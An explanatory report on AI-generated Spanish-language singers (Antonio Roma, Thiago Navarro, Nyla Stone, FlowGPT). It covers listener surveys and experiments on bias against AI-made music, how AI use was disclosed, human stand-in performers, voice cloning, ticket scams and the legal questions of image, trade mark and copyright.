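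### Does knowing change how people hear a song?

Surveys show that people want to be told when music is made with AI. In the latest Deezer and Ipsos survey, again of 9,000 people in eight countries, none of them Spain, 80% wanted clear labels on music made entirely or partly with AI. A smaller share, 41% of streaming users, would like to filter such music out. In Luminate's January 2026 survey, acceptance was highest for AI-made instrumental music, with 62% comfortable with it or indifferent to it, according to El Periódico. Acceptance was lowest for AI-made vocals, the part of Roma's records that people most associate with a person.

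Listeners need the labels. In Deezer and Ipsos's 2025 blind test, people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to identify all three correctly. The 3% success rate was worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each song would give 12.5%. People may have tended to mistake the AI songs for human ones, or many may have chosen not to answer.

Survey answers are a poor guide to how people react to a song, so psychologists have given the same music different labels. Daniel Shank and colleagues published three studies in 2023 under the title *AI Composer Bias*. In the first, people heard electronic and classical excerpts and guessed who had composed them. They liked an excerpt less when they thought it was by an AI. This doesn't show that the belief caused the dislike, because people may guess that an AI composed music they already find dull.

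In the second study, the researchers therefore told people that either a human or an AI had composed the electronic excerpts. The label didn't affect how much people liked the music. The third study repeated this with classical excerpts that sounded more human, and people liked the music less when they believed an AI had written it. In 2025, Alessandro Ansani and colleagues found a similar bias with performance, which is closer to Roma's case. Listeners liked music less when they thought an AI had performed it.

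A label probably lowers listeners' ratings of at least some music, judging by these experiments and the American research on artists who were said to have composed with AI. The effect depends on the style, and it should be relatively strong for flamenco, whose listeners value a voice that seems shaped by a particular person's life. Flamenco-pop, with its programmed beats and polished vocals, may be closer to the electronic music for which the label made no difference.

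The experiments also differ from Roma's case because participants heard unfamiliar excerpts and learned about the composer at the time, while many of his fans had played the songs for weeks before learning that he was an AI creation. Those fans may forgive a singer they already like, or feel more cheated than a stranger would. Researchers could cheaply and directly test how the label affects ratings of Roma's music by playing "Un loco" to people who have never heard it, telling half of them that the singer is a newcomer from Seville and the other half that he is an AI creation. With about 350 people, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Adding a recording of Amador singing the same song, with the same two descriptions, would separate the effect of the label from that of the voice.

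## Three other AI-created singers who met human performers

Antonio Roma's fans have had only a few weeks to react to his admission that AI created him. Fans of two more popular AI-created singers, Thiago Navarro and Nyla Stone, learned the same about them earlier in 2026. Human performers soon became involved with both characters. An older Chilean act, FlowGPT, appeared on stage with a human singer in 2023.

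### Thiago Navarro and Río Roma

Anier Cruz Revilla, a songwriter who lives in Miami, created Thiago Navarro in early 2026. Most reports describe Cruz as Cuban, though El Colombiano's *¿Ya escuchó Bonito, bonito?* calls him Venezuelan. According to Flooxer Now's *¿Sabias que la canción viral Bonito Bonito está creada con IA?*, Cruz was tired of the waiting and contracts involved in getting record companies to use his songs, so he invented his own singer. Criptik Sound's founders, by contrast, were marketing people who needed songs for their characters.

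"Bonito, bonito" is a cheerful song about coffee, smiles and hugs. According to El Comercio, Cruz wrote the lyrics and tried out sounds and arrangements, then left the voice and the rest to AI. He compares himself to a composer who writes for another singer. The AI work took a couple of days, according to Flooxer Now. It is less clear who composed the tune, and the same is true of Antonio Roma's songs. Cruz calls himself the creator of the songs in a statement quoted in La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Quién está detrás de ‘Bonito Bonito’?*, but El Comercio mentions tools that generate melodies.

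Cruz released the song on 3 August 2026. By 23 September its official video had more than eight million views, or about 157,000 a day. Navarro had 1.5 million monthly listeners on Spotify by then, over seven times as many as Roma had in late November.

Listeners kept telling Cruz that Río Roma, the Mexican pop duo of José Luis and Raúl Ortega, ought to sing the song. He had already tried to reach José Luis when a mutual friend brought them together in Miami. In September the duo released their own version, which opens with Navarro's generated voice and has Raúl's son Alex singing in the chorus. Many fans took the duo's involvement as a sign that the song had earned its success, according to La Prensa's *Río Roma y “Bonito, Bonito”*.

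Río Roma, who already had an audience, joined a hit under their own name and can drop the song whenever they like. Diego Amador Jr. has agreed to play a character at a concert that carries the character's name. Río Roma also have a recording in which they hold performers' rights, while Amador will have only his fee and whatever attention he wins at the concert, unless someone records it.

Songwriters have long paid session singers to record demos, rough versions meant to interest a star. Cruz's generated vocal ended up serving as a demo, but it became a hit before the stars were involved. Two established singers therefore got a song that the public already liked, though a session singer may have lost a day's work. Amador could try something similar by recording "Un loco" under his own name. That would probably add more to his 500 or so monthly listeners than one evening as Antonio Roma, because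 people could find the recording afterwards.

Cruz has not ruled out sending Navarro on tour as a hologram. The audience would hear the generated voice, as at a Hatsune Miku concert, and Cruz would not need a stand-in performer.

### Fans who found out late

Spotify labels Navarro an AI Persona, and YouTube marks his video as made with AI. His Instagram profile describes him as a digital artist, which could also describe a human who draws on a computer.

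Majo Pérez Comalini, who presents *Cada Día* on the Argentine channel El Nueve, often recommended Navarro's songs on air and on Instagram. Her producers asked him for a video greeting for her birthday and learned that he did not exist. According to El Nueve's *Un golpe al corazón* (2026), her colleagues then debated whether she would have been happier with an artificial greeting. She said she preferred the truth. She also contrasted Navarro with Gorillaz, whose listeners know from the start that the band is fictional, whereas she had grown fond of his music before learning that he did not exist.

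Her birthday is 29 July, five days before "Bonito, bonito" came out. Either she already knew his earlier songs or the channel has the order of events wrong. If the date is right, she could not have seen Spotify's label, which didn't appear to listeners until September. Even then, someone who heard the song in a TikTok clip might have missed the label.

El Comercio reports that some other people who had enjoyed the song began to question it when they learned where the voice came from. But by the time Elonce published *Un cafecito, riquito, riquito*, many of the complaints and jokes were about hearing the refrain in almost every video. That happens with hits by human singers too, so the backlash is poor evidence of how much AI itself put people off.

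Accounts also differ on whether anyone accused Cruz of copying. El Comercio mentions copyright reports and musicians who alleged similarities. La Prensa, writing at the end of October, describes users posting songs made with Suno that had similar ideas, feelings and even structures, but says these comparisons had nothing to do with plagiarism accusations or lawsuits. Both accounts could be right if the copyright reports were complaints to the platforms that never reached a court.

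A plausible technical reason for this is that song generators tend to produce typical songs, so people who ask for a happy song about gratitude and small pleasures are likely to get similar results. Antonio Roma could have the same problem, since another label can just as easily ask for romantic flamenco-pop with guitars.

### Nyla Stone and Fer Colalask

Nyla Stone sings soul and blues in Spanish. Her first video appeared in February 2026, and her biggest hit, "Ahora soy mi prioridad" ("Now I am my priority"), came out on 8 May. Infobae's *Quién es Nyla Stone, la cantante virtual que es un fenómeno* (2026) reported on 23 August that she had almost a million monthly listeners, and later reports gave a figure above a million. One TikTok clip of the song had more than 28.5 million views, according to Excélsior's *Ella es Nyla Stone, la cantante creada con IA que ‘la rompe’*.

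Telecinco names Nyla Stone among Criptik Sound's 15 singers, but no second source confirms this, so her connection with the label is uncertain. Her makers describe her as an independent project, according to La Nación's *Una tiktoker hizo un video con la canción de una IA*. She could still belong to the label, because musicians also call small companies outside the major record groups "independent". Spotify credits Desireé Perea Garrido with the lyrics, composition, studio production and synthesizer. If Telecinco is wrong, Criptik Sound earns nothing from Nyla Stone's streams, and its stated quarterly income would have to come from Antonio Roma and less popular singers, which would make the figure harder to believe.

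If Perea Garrido did play the synthesizer part credited to her, she is a performer on the records and may hold performers' rights in them, even though nobody sang. Antonio Roma's records have no known performer.

Her makers disclosed the use of AI, but inconsistently. Excélsior found a statement on her official pages and an AI label on her first YouTube video. Instagram classed her account as an "AI creator". Her Spotify profile had no such notice in August, before the AI Persona label appeared. Prensa Libre's *Nyla Stone* reports criticism that her accounts carried no clear warning. Many listeners missed the disclosures. Young people filmed themselves telling their mothers that their favourite singer was artificial, and Infobae found users who insisted they had seen her live.

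Swindlers took advantage of the demand for Nyla Stone concerts, which nobody was legitimately supplying. Advertisements appeared in several countries, people complained of fraud, and whoever ran her account had to tell fans not to buy tickets because she doesn't perform. Criptik Sound arranged a concert for a much less popular AI singer by hiring a human. The Madrid listing is vague about AI, but it names the man who will appear, and there will be live singing.

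A possible stand-in for Nyla Stone, the Venezuelan influencer Fer Colalask, was already on TikTok. Followers told Colalask, who lives in Chile, that she looked like the singer, who has long black hair and light eyes. She found this funny and began posting videos of herself copying the singer's look and miming to her songs. She said she then received a warning. 24 Horas' *Influencer se volvió viral por su parecido con Nyla Stone* (2026) reported it on 30 August and, like Crónica, said only that the message was attributed to Nyla Stone. La Nación says it came from the singer's account.

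The message said that Colalask's use of the project's name and identity could make people think she was Nyla Stone, and threatened to bring in lawyers to protect "the brand and the project". Colalask replied that her videos were jokes, that she wasn't trying to make money and that nobody was really confused. She posts under her own name and has shown how she does the make-up. La Nación sees some merit in the complaint, because TikTok shows people single clips and a user who sees only one may well take her for the singer. The press has reported no lawsuit, and the dispute mostly brought Colalask more viewers.

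### What a label can own in a fictional face

Nyla Stone can't rely on the right to control the use of her own image, as a human singer could, because only people have that right. Her makers would need a right of their own, and there are three main possibilities.

Under EU law, copyright protects only a human author's own intellectual creation, and a face that an image generator produced from a short description probably fails that test. Someone who made many creative choices while developing and editing the picture would have a better claim. Even then, copyright would protect the picture or the developed character, not general features such as black hair and light eyes.

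Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a comparable problem in 2013, after a supermarket chain advertised carnival costumes with photographs of people dressed as Pippi Longstocking. The court accepted that copyright can protect a fictional character, but held that borrowing a few outward features, such as the red plaits and freckles, did not infringe it. Nyla Stone's makers would have less to rely on, because she has a look, a voice and some songs about heartbreak, but not the personality and stories that a court can examine in Pippi's case.

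Trade mark law suits them better because it doesn't require a human author. A company can register a singer's name for music and concerts, and sometimes a face. In 2017 a board of appeal at the EU's trade mark office accepted a photograph of the Dutch model Maartje Verhoef as a trade mark. The owner can then stop others from using the mark in business in ways likely to confuse customers. But a registration applies only in the territory where it was made, so a European trade mark would not help against videos posted in Chile for a Chilean audience. The makers would also have to show that Colalask was doing business under the name. She denies seeking profit, though influencers can earn money from popular videos without selling anything in them.

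The last possible claim is unfair competition. Chile's 2007 law covers conduct that breaches good faith and uses illegitimate means to draw customers away from a business. That easily describes a swindler who sells tickets to a fake Nyla Stone concert, but the case is much weaker against a woman who mimes to the songs and sends viewers back to them. Colalask does introduce herself as Nyla Stone in one caption, but she adds that karma doesn't work on AI, so the joke depends on viewers knowing that the singer is artificial.

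The makers' best argument is therefore about the name. They could reasonably ask Colalask to write "parody" on each video, but they would struggle to stop her from looking as she does. If they had based the character on photographs of her, she would have a claim against them for using her image, but nobody has alleged that they did.

Amador's resemblance to Antonio Roma got him a job. The main legal difference between him and Colalask is that he has permission, since the organisers want him to use the character's name and songs. The commercial difference is smaller than the two outcomes suggest, because each performer physically portrays a character that has no body and draws attention to it. Colalask did so without payment, and the makers who opposed her might have gained more by offering her a contract, although miming in short videos doesn't show that she could sing a concert.

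Criptik Sound would have even more trouble claiming Antonio Roma's look for itself, because Amador had the curls and beard before the label found him. He would be wise to check that his contract doesn't restrict how he dresses or performs after February.

### FlowGPT and Jordan 23

The Chilean producer Mauricio Bustos, also known as Maury Senpai, created FlowGPT and presented it as a robot and the first artist based on GPT technology. On 4 October 2023 he released "NostalgIA", a reggaetón song with imitations of Justin Bieber, Daddy Yankee and the Puerto Rican star Bad Bunny. It had 9.3 million YouTube views within a month, according to Know Your Meme's *Bad Bunny AI Song "NostalgIA" Controversy*.

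The production involved more human work than the robot image suggests. Sounding Out!'s *This AI will heat up any club* reports that Bustos wrote lyrics, studied the singers' voices closely and used Kits.ai, a tool best known for voice conversion. If he used it that way, a person probably sang the song first. FlowGPT is therefore a borderline case of an AI-created singer, with an invented identity but voices copied from three real singers.

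On 7 November, Bad Bunny told fans on WhatsApp that anyone who liked the song should leave his channel and that he didn't want them on his tour. FlowGPT replied by offering him the song free, with all rights, if he credited the project, and suggested that he record it himself (Trujillo, 2023, *AI producer FlowGPT responds to Bad Bunny with an offer and warning*). Within weeks, most platforms had removed the song.

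Bustos and Cruz each had a popular AI recording that a star could take over. Río Roma accepted Cruz's, but Bad Bunny did not accept Bustos's. Many things could explain the difference, including taste, but it may have mattered that Bustos had copied Bad Bunny's voice without asking, while Cruz had used a voice that belonged to nobody. As far as anyone knows, Antonio Roma's voice is not copied from a real singer either, and no singer has complained that it is.

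Sounding Out! defends FlowGPT as part of reggaetón's long tradition of imitation, in which producers reused Jamaican dancehall rhythm tracks, known as riddims. Flamenco singers also learn by copying one another. But a cloned voice, unlike a borrowed riddim, can make listeners think that a particular singer took part.

Soon after the quarrel, FlowGPT appeared at a concert by Jordan 23, a Chilean singer and rapper known for hits such as "Bailando" and "Cabaña". Izquierdo, in *Tras su “round” con Bad Bunny*, calls this FlowGPT's live debut. FlowGPT sang excerpts from "NostalgIA" and another song, Demo IV, with Jordan 23, and the audience was thrilled.

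The most likely date is 23 November 2023. Concert Archives' *El Jordan 23 Concert History* lists him at the Movistar Arena in Santiago that day and at a festival, Vibra Fest, on 10 December. Both dates are after Bad Bunny's message, but "a Jordan 23 concert" describes the arena show better. The list doesn't mention FlowGPT and may be incomplete, so the date is an inference.

It is also unclear what the audience saw and heard. A person in costume could have performed with Jordan 23, or a screen could have shown the robot. The voice could have been the recording, a live singer, or a live singer with software changing his voice as he sang. Playback would have been the easiest choice for "NostalgIA", because otherwise one person would have had to reproduce three famous voices. A phone video could help settle the question. If the vocal matched the released track breath for breath, it was almost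 certainly playback.

If the November date is right, FlowGPT appeared on stage only about seven weeks after its hit, compared with almost six months between Antonio Roma's launch and his planned concert. But a guest spot is much easier to arrange. People had bought tickets to see Jordan 23, and FlowGPT was a surprise guest for a few minutes. In Madrid the fictional singer is the advertised attraction, so the ticket sales provide some evidence of demand, which the Chilean appearance could not.

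### The four singers side by side

The contracts are private, so the last column gives the people who would normally be paid for each kind of work.

| | Who writes | Who sings on record | Who sings on stage | Was AI use disclosed? | Who is probably paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Roma | the label's founders and staff, by their account | nobody; generated vocal | Diego Amador Jr., planned for February 2027 | yes, in a video in November; the hall's listing says only "technology" | the label and songwriters; Amador and four players for the concert |
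| Thiago Navarro | Cruz wrote the lyrics; his share of the tune is unclear | nobody; generated vocal. Río Roma sing on their own version | nobody so far | yes, on Spotify and YouTube | Cruz; Río Roma for their version |
| Nyla Stone | Perea Garrido, according to the credits | nobody; generated vocal | nobody; the advertised concerts were false | yes, but unevenly, and not on Spotify in August | Perea Garrido and whoever owns the project |
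| FlowGPT | Bustos | cloned voices of three stars, probably over a human guide vocal | FlowGPT with Jordan 23; live or playback unknown | yes, it was presented as a robot | Bustos, until platforms removed the song; any concert fee is unknown |
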